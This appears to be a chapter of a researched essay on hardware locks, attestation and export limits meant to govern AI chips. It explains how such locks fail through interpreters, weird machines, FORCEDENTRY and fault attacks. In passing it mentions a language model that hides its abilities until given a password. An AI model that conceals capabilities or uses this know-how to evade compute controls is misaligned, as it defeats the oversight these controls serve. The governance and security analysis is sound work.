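Before starting the next program in the chain, each program combines that program's fingerprint with the value in a protected register. A toy register might multiply its current value by 10, add the fingerprint, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Starting from 0, the fingerprints 4, 7 and 2 give 4, then 47, then 84. If someone alters the middle program and its fingerprint becomes 8, the values are 4, 48 and 94. Software can add fingerprints to the register but can't reset it without restarting the device. Real devices use a function for which nobody knows how to find a different series of fingerprints that gives the same result.

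The distant computer then sends a random number. The device signs that number and the register's value with a private key that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The random number changes each time, so an old reply can't be reused.

A company could use attestation to protect a model's weights by distributing them encrypted and sending the decryption key only to chips shown to be running approved software. But attestation shows only which programs a device loaded, and what those programs do afterwards depends on the data they receive.

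### Approved programs that run other programs

A signature on a web browser covers only the browser's own code. The lock treats the pages people open as data, although the browser will run any JavaScript program on them. Spreadsheets run formulas in the same way, and many games run scripts that control their characters. One emulator is enough to make a device universal, so approving one such program amounts, in principle, to approving every program that fits in the device's memory.

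The loss of speed can be small. In naklitechie's tests, microGPT ran in the Chrome browser at about a third of the speed of a compiled program on the same laptop. Browsers reach this speed by translating JavaScript into machine code. If the operating system bans apps from running code they generate, it has to exempt browsers from the ban.

AI software widens the gap, because a program that runs language models reads weights from a file much as a browser reads a page. Once approved, the program can run any model in the same format. It could check the weights for a signature, but then somebody would have to sign every fine-tuned version and every adapter. Users could also switch to another approved program that does arithmetic on files, such as the databases that Sun and colleagues used to run Llama.

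A regulator could refuse to approve any interpreter, but that would leave people without browsers or spreadsheets. The alternative is to approve interpreters and restrict what they load.

### Apple's rules on downloaded code

Apple has tried to restrict interpreters since the early years of the iPhone. A technical ban would require identifying every program that interprets its data as instructions, so Apple relies on a contract with developers and on reviewers who examine each app.

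Apple's early iPhone developer agreement banned all interpreted code except code run by Apple's own interpreters, according to iClarified's *Apple Eases Restriction on Interpreted Code Use* (2010). In June 2010 Apple began to allow other interpreted code for minor features, with its written consent. MacRumors' *Apple Eases Up on Restrictions on Interpreted Code in iPhone Developer Agreement* (2010) notes that this let game developers keep using scripting languages such as Lua.

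Apple's current developer agreement still bars apps from downloading executable code, but it lets them download interpreted code that doesn't change the app's primary purpose, bypass the phone's security features, or create a store for other apps. Apps for learning to program may download and run executable code if it takes up no more than 80 per cent of the screen and the user can see and edit all of its source.

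Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also forbid an app to download code that "introduces or changes features or functionality" (rule 2.5.2), even if the app reaches the phone through one of the rival marketplaces that Apple permits in the European Union and Japan. Browsers must use Apple's own engine unless Apple grants an exception. Rule 4.7 allows plug-ins, chatbots, mini apps written in web languages, and emulators of PCs and old consoles, but makes the developer responsible for all such software offered in the app. Neither 9to5Mac's account of the June 2026 revision nor *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026), which covers the October revision, lists any changes to these rules.

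The exceptions allow a wide range of programs to run. In 2024 Apple approved UTM SE, an app that imitates a PC well enough to run Windows or Linux. It is slow because iPhones don't let it translate PC instructions into machine code, but the lock no longer restricts which PC programs the phone can run.

The guidelines also ban one particular computation, mining cryptocurrency on the phone. Reviewers can enforce this only if the app behaves during review as it will later. Apple already prohibited hidden features, and in October 2026 it added rule 2.5.19 against apps that behave differently after approval than during review. Rijo describes apps that revealed a tool for making fake nude images only once they were in the store. They hid what they could do, like the language model that acts as a calculator until someone types a password.

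AI coding apps have made the line harder to draw. A user describes a program in ordinary words, the AI writes it, and the phone has to run the result to show what it does. In March 2026 Apple blocked updates to several of these apps. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), the company said that it had no rule specifically against them and cited rule 2.5.2. *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (2026) notes that Apple also removed an app called Anything. In May it approved an update to another of the apps, Replit, for the first time in four months. AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) reports that neither company explained whether Replit had changed how it previews programs. Other developers therefore can't learn from the case what Apple will accept. A company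 can decide case by case what to allow in its own store, but a government that punished people for breaking such a rule would have to define much more exactly what it forbade.

None of this keeps AI models off iPhones. Several apps in the store download open-weight models and run them on the phone, and Apple treats the weights as data. In its guidelines, Apple suggests that people who want an app only for friends and family install it themselves for free with Xcode, its programming tool. Apple's lock mainly controls which programs developers can distribute to the public, and it is a much weaker barrier for someone willing to build an app or have an AI agent build it.

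### Locks for AI chips

Approving programs one by one would be even less practical in an AI data centre, where engineers write new programs for the chips every day. Most proposals for locks on AI chips therefore have the chip measure or limit what it does, whatever program it is running.

Two reports from 2024 set out the early ideas. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposed building a security module into AI chips that could attest to how their owners used them. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, described two mechanisms in more detail. An offline licence lets a chip run at full speed until it uses up a signed allowance, after which its owner must obtain another. A fixed set lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a particular group of other chips, so nobody can combine many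 small groups into a cluster for ordinary large-scale training. This would do little to stop inference, because a small group can run even a large model.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British government research agency ARIA, proposed a more general system called FlexHEG. A small extra computer, the guarantee processor, would monitor each AI chip and check that its work obeyed a set of rules. A secure enclosure around both would protect them from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways to build the system, from changes to existing chips' firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) to new hardware. The design it examines most closely, the interlock, puts the guarantee processor on the path that data takes into and out of the chip.

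To enforce a cap of 10^25 training operations, for example, the guarantee processors could count the operations in each step and attach a signed running total to the weights. The total would move with the weights between chips, and the processors would halt training once the total reached the cap. This avoids much of the guesswork in estimating a chip's work from its power draw, but Rice's theorem still applies to guarantee processors, as it does to any other checker.

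The "flexible" in FlexHEG means that the rules can change after the chips leave the factory, which gives great power to whoever signs the changes. If one government held the only key, it could switch off chips that other countries had bought. The chips could instead accept new rules only if, say, three of four governments signed them. Each government would also have to trust the hardware, so the FlexHEG design is meant to be open to inspection.

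Location checks are simpler and further along. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated a check on Nvidia's H100 chips that uses the delay in a chip's reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow answer is inconclusive, because the network may have been busy. The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could answer from Singapore on behalf of a chip somewhere else.

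| Proposal | What the chip would measure | Who would hold the keys | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence | Its use, against a signed allowance | The licensing authority | Server processors with features that a signed licence unlocks |
| Fixed set | Which chips it is connected to | The manufacturer | A design |
| FlexHEG | Data and instructions entering the chip | Whoever signs the rules, possibly several governments | Device keys, signed firmware and attestation, but no guarantee processor on sale |
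| Location check | The delay in its own signed replies | The manufacturer, which vouches for each chip's key | A demonstration on H100s |

Nvidia makes the existing parts in the FlexHEG row and has included them in its data-centre chips since the H100. Customers use attestation to check that a cloud company can't read their data. Some of the hardware a regulator would need therefore already exists, but the chips' users currently use it for their own benefit, and nothing forces them to use it.

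### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Chip Security Act is the closest of these ideas to becoming law, but it concerns where chips are rather than what they run. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the House version in May 2025. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says its purpose is to detect and prevent the smuggling of advanced chips to unauthorised countries and users.

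The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In July the bill was expected to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). In mid-November Congress was still negotiating, and the final text of the defence bill was due in December.

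*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The requirement doesn't limit which programs or models the chip may run, so a buyer in an approved country could use it for anything.

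The mechanism doesn't have to be a lock. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations (statements by a company, not cryptographic proofs by a chip) and location pings as options. Commerce would choose among them, and one would be enough. Rehman objects that the text asks only for "periodic" inspections. A data centre owner who can predict the date can move smuggled chips out before the inspectors arrive.

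In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. The demonstration on H100s suggests that he is right about the basic method, though determined smugglers might still defeat it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects instead that location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips.

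The choice of mechanism also matters for later rules. Inspections would leave the chips unchanged, but pings would require every exported chip to have a protected key and software that its owner can't replace. A lock on programs needs both. The bill would make Commerce study further methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, so location checks might not be the last requirement.

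### How long locks have held

For decades, people have tried to break the locks on their own consoles and phones. The table gives the time from each device's launch until someone publicly ran unapproved programs on it. These times are approximate because a partial break often came months before a usable one.

| Device | Launch | First public break | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | June 2007 | summer 2007 | about a month |
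| PlayStation Portable | December 2004 | spring 2005 | about 5 months |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | early 2018 | about a year |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 2010 | over 3 years |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | over 12 years |

The PlayStation 3's lock may have lasted as long as it did partly because Sony let owners install Linux, so people who just wanted to program the machine had no need to break the lock. Sony removed that option in April 2010, soon after a hacker announced a way past some of the console's restrictions. By the end of the year, hackers had found that Sony's signing software had reused a number that should have been random each time, which let them calculate a private key. They could then sign their own programs, and the console's chain of checks accepted them.

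Microsoft put far more effort into the Xbox One. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived, Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026) mentions a 2019 talk in which the security engineer Tony Chen explained the design. It treated the owner as the attacker and trusted nothing outside the main processor chip, including the console's own memory and disk. In 2024 a hacker used Game Script, an approved app that ran its users' scripts, to run unapproved programs in the part of the system that handles ordinary apps. The hack did not breach the separate compartment where the console runs games.

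In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a much deeper hack of the Xbox One that uses precisely timed changes to the processor's voltage. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the hack is very complex and works only on the original model, but that no update can fix it.

*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) attributes the console's 12 years without being hacked mostly to a lack of interest. Microsoft let people run their own programs in a developer mode, and most of the console's games were also available on PCs, so attackers had little to gain from breaking it. This explanation is plausible, but one console isn't enough to separate the effect of good design from that of low interest.

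Attackers have had more to gain from breaking into phones, and phone makers have kept improving the locks. In January 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought undisclosed security flaws, offered up to $2 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely without the user doing anything. Even so, later that year a researcher published a flaw in the boot program of every iPhone model released from 2011 to 2017. Apple couldn't repair those phones because the boot program is stored in read-only memory, which neither attackers nor Apple can change.

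Most of these attackers were hobbyists or people who wanted free games. The attackers of a lock on AI chips would be companies and governments, for whom a single chip is worth tens of thousands of dollars and a cluster far more. But some of their work would be harder. A pirate who breaks one console can copy a game for everyone, while an attack that involves wiring up a circuit board has to be repeated on every chip, and a large training run needs thousands of chips. Inspectors can also visit a data centre, but they can't check consoles in 50 million homes. A lock that lasts as long as the PlayStation 3's would be enough for a rule meant to hold for eighteen months, provided that the flaw that eventually breaks it can't be exploited by anyone who downloads a file.

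All of these designs are hardest to secure against someone who physically possesses the device. Researchers showed in 2025 that inexpensive equipment and physical access to a server were enough to defeat the protections of current secure processors, including their attestation. The owner of an AI chip has continuous physical access to it. Until manufacturers can build an enclosure that reliably resists or reveals tampering, a regulator can't rely on a chip's signed report alone, and someone has to inspect the chip in person.

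## Weird machines and how locks fail

A lock checks a program's signature when the device loads it, but many attacks target an approved program after it has passed that check. The attacker gives the running program input that makes it do things its developers never intended, and can then choose further inputs to direct it step by step, as a programmer directs a computer. Security researchers call this unintended computer a weird machine.

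According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term "weird machine" first appeared in a 2009 talk, which described advanced attacks as finding a weird machine inside the target and programming it. Sergey Bratus and four colleagues traced the idea's history in *Exploit Programming* (2011). Until then, it was easy to see attacks as unrelated tricks. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, recalls that in the 1990s a few changes to processors and compilers seemed likely to end most attacks. Manufacturers made the changes, which stopped attackers from running their own machine code, so attackers assembled programs from fragments of the target's code instead.

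### States that nobody intended

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) defines weird machines exactly. The definition starts with the machine the developers had in mind, which Dullien calls the intended finite-state machine. It has a finite list of states and rules for what each input does in each state. A cash machine, for example, goes from "waiting for a card" to "waiting for a PIN" when someone inserts a card, and no rule leads to "paying out" without the right PIN. Programmers write software that imitates the intended machine on a general-purpose processor.

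The processor has far more states than the intended machine. Some represent an intended state, and others occur briefly on the way from one intended state to the next. Dullien calls all the rest weird states. Programming errors are probably the most common cause of weird states, but a hardware fault or a damaged copy of the program can also cause them.

Software in a weird state usually keeps running. It still responds to each input with the steps its programmers wrote, but those steps now act on data they weren't written for. Each input works as an instruction, and together the inputs form a program. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security rule of the intended machine, such as "no cash without a PIN". Writing an exploit is laborious because nobody designed the instructions, so the attacker has to work out what each one does.

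### A password server and one flipped bit

Dullien illustrates this with a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each pair a password and a secret. A user sends a pair. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. If it already has that password, it prints the stored secret and deletes the stored pair. The numbers have 32 bits, so a guess at an unknown password has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right.

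The attacker in this example is unrealistically powerful. They can pause the server once, at any moment, and flip any one bit in its memory, except in the few cells that hold its current calculation. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how the programmer stored the pairs.

In one version, the server uses a linked list. Each entry takes up three memory cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next entry. Unused entries form a second list, linked in the same way. Dullien's attack uses nine requests, but a shorter one works on the same principle. The attacker stores the password 500 with the secret 600. The defender then stores a pair that the attacker doesn't know.

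| Cell | Contents | Role before the flip | Role after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | attacker's password | none |
| 21 | 600 | attacker's secret | a password |
| 22 | 0 | end of the list | a secret |
| 23 | 8,241 | defender's password | defender's password and also an address |
| 24 | 3,977 | defender's secret | defender's secret |
| 25 | 20, then 21 | address of the next entry | address of the next entry |

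The attacker flips the last bit of cell 25, changing the address there from 20 to 21, and then sends 600 as a password. The server begins every search with the newest entry, in cell 23, and finds no match there. It follows the address in cell 25 to cell 21, reads the 600 there as a password and accepts it. It prints the 0 in cell 22, then treats cells 21 to 23 as a used-up entry and adds them to the list of unused ones. In doing so, it writes the address of the next unused entry, 26, into cell 23, replacing the defender's password. The attacker can predict this number because the server fills its memory in order. They send 26, and the server prints 3,977.

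The server ran only its own instructions, and only in an order that its code allowed. Neither a signature check nor a defence that monitors a program for unauthorised jumps would have detected a problem.

The other version stores the pairs in a flat array of 10,000 cells, alternating passwords and secrets. No cell contains an address, so a flipped bit can change a number but can't make the server treat a secret as a password. Suppose the flip changes a password from 500 to 501. An attacker who knew the old password could have fetched the secret and stored it again under 501 without flipping anything, and an attacker who didn't know the old password doesn't know the new one either. A flip can also create a weird state in which two pairs have the same password. The server then returns one secret on the first request and the other on the second, but an attacker could have obtained the same outputs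 without the flip.

To imitate the flip, the attacker may need extra requests to fill up to 4,999 earlier places with dummy pairs and empty them afterwards. Dullien puts the total at no more than 10,000 requests. The flip therefore helps the attacker no more than 10,000 additional guesses would, and together those guesses would have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of succeeding. This protection slows the server, which may have to look through all 5,000 places at every request.

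The proof applies to a game in which the defender stores a secret and never collects it. In Dullien's code, the server deletes a pair by setting the password to 0, but it leaves the secret in the neighbouring cell. If the defender had collected the secret, an attacker could still retrieve it by flipping the last bit of the empty password cell, which would make the password 1, and then requesting the secret with that password. Guaranteeing that deleted secrets are erased would require changing the server and writing a different proof.

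### Why Turing-completeness is the wrong test

After the flip, the attack on the linked list needed only two requests, far short of universal computation, to break the one rule that mattered. In a 2018 blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, Dullien complains that security researchers still treat Turing-completeness as a sign of danger. Gwern, for example, writes that accidental Turing-completeness often leads to serious security problems because attackers can use the Turing-complete parts against the rest of the system.

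Dullien replies that Turing-completeness is too easy to achieve to be informative. Given unlimited memory, a machine can be Turing-complete with a single instruction that subtracts and jumps if the result isn't zero. JavaScript and font-drawing software are Turing-complete too. But a script on a web page can perform any computation and still be unable to read the user's other files, unless a flaw lets it reach them. An attacker cares about which states the target can reach. By this standard, the slide shows and card games that people have turned into computers aren't weird machines, because they do only what their rules allow.

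The older usage persists in *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026), where Collins, Cumberland and colleagues argue that the software that sets up encrypted web connections is Turing-complete because it has memory, arithmetic, conditions and loops. Almost any large program has these features. Their more worrying claim is about which states the software can reach: a sequence of permitted steps can take a connection past a security check.

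Turing-completeness still matters when judging a lock on AI models, because a Turing-complete program such as a browser can get around the lock without exploiting a flaw. But whether an attacker can remove the lock altogether depends on which states the device's software can reach.

### A definition without mind-reading

A difficulty with Dullien's definition is that developers seldom write down the machine they intend. Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, start with something that does exist, the program in the high-level language in which its developers wrote it. A compiler translates this program, V, into a lower-level version, V↓. An attacker's input or code, A, is an exploit if it makes V↓ behave in a way that nothing written in the high-level language could make V behave:

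A is an exploit of V if there is no C such that C[V] behaves like A[V↓].

Here C[V] means V combined with surrounding code C. The weird machine is the set of behaviours that exploits can produce.

In one of their examples, the original program reads a user's number, which the language guarantees is a whole number, and prints that user's record. The translated version accepts any text and pastes it into a database query, so someone who types "0 OR true" gets everybody's records. That input is an exploit because no whole number could have produced the same result.

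This definition compares two things that exist, the original program and its translation, but it assumes that the original is correct. If a programmer forgets to make a cash machine check the PIN, both versions pay out without checking it, so this doesn't count as an exploit. Paykin and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, in which an attack reveals a fixed password inside a C program. That doesn't count either, because C doesn't guarantee that the password stays hidden and another C program could have printed the same text. Dullien's definition does cover such mistakes, if someone can say what the developers intended.

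### A computer made of drawing commands

In 2021 the research group Citizen Lab captured FORCEDENTRY, an attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone. It came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone spyware to governments. Beer and Groß, of Google's security team Project Zero, analyzed it and ranked it among the most technically sophisticated attacks they had seen. NSO needed only the victim's phone number or Apple username. The victim didn't have to tap anything, because the phone processed an image in the attacker's message before showing it.

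The attack relied on JBIG2, an image format from the late 1990s for black-and-white scans. To save space, a JBIG2 file stores the shape of a letter once and then lists the places where it occurs. It can also correct a shape by combining its pixels with others through logical operations, including AND and XOR. XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The file is just a list of drawing commands that the decoder carries out once, from beginning to end, and it contains no scripts.

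A counting error in the decoder let drawing commands reach beyond the edge of the picture into other parts of memory, where the bits were not pixels. Logical operations work equally well on any bits. XOR with 1 flips a bit, so AND followed by XOR with 1 is a NAND, and NANDs are enough to build every other circuit. NSO used more than 70,000 commands to build a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a circuit for comparing numbers. Adding one column of binary digits takes five operations if XOR is available, so a 64-bit addition takes 320. At that rate, 70,000 commands would be enough for about 200 additions.

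A list of commands that runs once is not strictly Turing-complete, for the same reason that a language with only counted loops is not, though Beer and Groß jokingly call the format Turing-complete. The format had always included the logical operations. They became dangerous when they could reach the rest of the program's memory, which supports Dullien's view of what to look for.

This computer was slower than JavaScript, but it only had to search memory, do some arithmetic and prepare the next stage of the attack, which would break out of the restricted part of the phone where the decoder ran. An attacker who gets far enough can stop using the weird machine and run ordinary programs at full speed. Slowness makes a slide show useless for running an AI model, but it doesn't prevent an attack that only has to open a lock once.

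The decoder was part of the iPhone's own signed software. NSO supplied only a picture, which the phone treated as data. Apple fixed the error on 13 September 2021. It also reduced the number of image formats, previously more than 20, that could reach that part of the phone through a message. The second change may have been more useful, since it removed states that an attacker could reach through errors nobody had yet found. Dullien recommends defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program. If a defence blocks only one technique, attackers have to find a way around it only once and can reuse it in later attacks.

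### AI models that find flaws

The hard parts of an attack are finding a way into a weird state and working out how to program the resulting machine. AI models can now do both. In February 2026, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, serious flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. By May, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and estimated that 6,202 were serious (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*). *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (Help Net Security) adds that the model can write exploits for new flaws on its own.

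Some reports in these counts are ruled out when checked. In November, Anthropic (2026) lowered three totals on its public record of reported flaws, mainly because many reports turned out to describe the same bugs. But Ticong reports that so many flaws are being found that checking, disclosing and repairing them now limits progress more than finding them does.

Manufacturers can use the same models to test a lock before they sell it, and they have the advantage of seeing the source code. But attackers can keep trying for the rest of the device's life, and a lock that withstood the best model of 2026 will still be in use when much better ones are available. This matters most for the boot program, because no update can repair it.

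### Proofs that a flaw is absent

Testing can find flaws but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can show this, within stated limits. A person or an AI model writes a specification of exactly what the program must do and a proof that the program meets it for every permitted input. A small, separate program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a developer needs a proof for only one program and can write that program to make the proof easier. The proof can also include reasoning that an automatic verifier would miss, such as the algebra showing that *a* + (15 − *a*) is always 15.

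The obstacle was the amount of work required. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls everything else on a computer. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of Linux would take more than 90,000 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites seL4 in arguing that AI will make verification common. He expects language models to be especially good at writing proofs because their inventions do no harm: the checker rejects any nonsense, and the model tries again.

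In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem showed how much easier formal verification had become. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, including around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs. A bug that makes a property false must be fixed before the property can be proved.

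The comparison with seL4 flatters the newer project, because its proofs establish much less. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says. Most of the new ones show only that a program doesn't crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 small test programs that developers had already written to feed random inputs to the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could pass and still give wrong answers, or have a flaw in a function that none of the test programs use. (OpenNET mentions one stronger result, a proof that Linux's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.)

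Ruling out memory errors is still valuable, since FORCEDENTRY exploited one. But the proofs also assume a particular chip design, RISC-V, and a mathematical model of Linux. Most phones and servers use other chips, and compilers produce different machine code for them. Proofs are starting to cover other designs too. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the design used in most PCs and servers.

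Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that proofs that take little effort to produce could free security from having to keep repairing new flaws. That is plausible for the part of a lock that checks signatures, which can be as small as seL4. It is much further off for a whole phone with a browser and dozens of file formats, and it does nothing for devices already in use with flawed boot programs.

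### What the proofs leave out

A test in April 2026 showed where bugs remain when the proofs are sound. Ten AI agents had written a compression program in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and had proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes how a Claude agent that didn't know about the proofs attacked the program with 105 million test inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code.

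It did find two bugs outside the proofs. The part that opens archive files, which had no proofs, could run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on and every Lean proof assumes is correct. To reserve space for data, the runtime added 24 to the requested size. If the size was close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to a small number, and the runtime reserved a tiny space for an enormous amount of data. FORCEDENTRY exploited the same type of counting error.

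A specification can be wrong even if the proof is correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the history of locks supports their claim. An obvious specification for a lock is "the device loads only programs with a valid signature". An iPhone could have met this specification while a picture was turning its decoder into a computer. A stronger specification would also have to say what approved programs may do with data. For a lock against forbidden models, it would also need a mathematical definition of those models, which nobody has.

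Hardware faults are another gap, because a proof about software assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. The 2026 attack on the Xbox One broke that assumption by disturbing the chip's voltage. Collins and colleagues cite such an attack on the earlier Xbox 360 that used equipment costing under $100. Some fault attacks don't require touching the device. On certain memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and in 2015 Mark Seaborn and Dullien used this effect to let an ordinary program take control of a computer. An attacker who can flip one bit is therefore more realistic than the password server example suggests.

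Processors also have side effects that most proofs ignore. To save time, they predict which instructions will come next and start on them early, and wrong predictions leave traces that a program can measure. Researchers revealed this in 2018, when it seemed limited to a few chips. *Technical Perspective* now reports more than 50 families of such effects and no obvious way to remove them without losing the speed they provide. Researchers have even used these effects to perform computations.

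Designers can prepare for some faults, as in the flat array, but the proof for that design covers only a single flipped bit. Even so, using proofs to remove software flaws would push many attackers towards the hardware, where they have to start most attacks afresh on each chip.

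## Rules that limit hardware instead of programs

A rule on which machines people may own, sell or connect needs neither a checker nor a lock, because nobody has to find out what a machine is running. The difficulty is in defining which machines the rule covers. Any general-purpose computer with enough storage can do the forbidden computation, so the rule has to separate machines by how fast they do arithmetic, how much they store and how quickly they exchange data with each other. These are differences of degree, so lawmakers have to choose a numerical cutoff.

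### How US export rules rate a chip

For AI chips, the US government uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the most multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform, in trillions a second. The 2 is there because data sheets count each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is 494.5 trillion steps, so its TPP is

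2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its rating is the same for both because the rating multiplies speed by bit length. If the rating left out bit length, a chip would look more powerful just for using less precise numbers.

The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and the H100's is about 19. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of only 3,956, but the rule would still cover them because their density would still be about 19.

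| Chip | Trillions of operations a second × bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming card | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 D, gaming card for China | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 |
| AMD V80, FPGA | 25 × 8 | 200 |

A gaming card is exempt if it rates below 4,800 and its manufacturer doesn't design or market it for data centres. The RTX 5090 rates too high for this exemption, but exporters may still be able to notify the government in advance instead of applying for a licence. The rule uses a chip's highest rating. The 5090's slower 16-bit mode, which the training estimates assumed, would give only about 3,360. Nvidia also launched the RTX 5090 D, which rates just below the limit, for Chinese buyers. Four of these cards have a higher combined rating than one H100, though the links between them are much slower.

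The rule lists FPGAs among the chips it covers, under the term "field-programmable logic devices". But the V80, an FPGA, rates at one twenty-fourth of the limit, even though it can run a small model about as fast as an A100.

Regulators have already had to revise this limit. The first version, from October 2022, restricted a chip only if it also had very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same arithmetic performance. A year later, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the criteria with simpler ones that ignore links.

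The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the policy in January 2026. The government had normally refused licences for China, but it now considers them case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The MI325X rates about 20,900, so officials seem to have fitted the limit to an existing product. An independent US laboratory must test samples of the chips, and China and Macau together may receive at most half as many of each model as US customers. Inspectors can check these conditions by measuring and counting. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, checked in August 2026, still requires applicants to state the total TPP of what they export.

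### The computer export limits of the 1990s

An earlier U.S. rule, in force from the early 1990s, restricted exports of computers above a certain performance level, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 | definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | definition of a supercomputer |
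| January 1996 | 7,000 | civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and similar countries |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | the same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | the same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | all buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | the same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | the same |

*Export Controls* (2002), by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions to the export limit on computer speed since 1993, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. At 400 billion operations a second, the laptop from the earlier estimates would run at roughly twice the 2002 limit.

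The limit rose because ordinary computers kept reaching it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that officials chose 28,000 because the industry expected a computer with eight mass-market processors and a rating of 26,000 to be widely available within months. For the 2002 increase, the White House relied on a forecast that ten companies would soon be selling servers with a rating near 190,000. When GAO asked the companies in May, only Unisys was making one.

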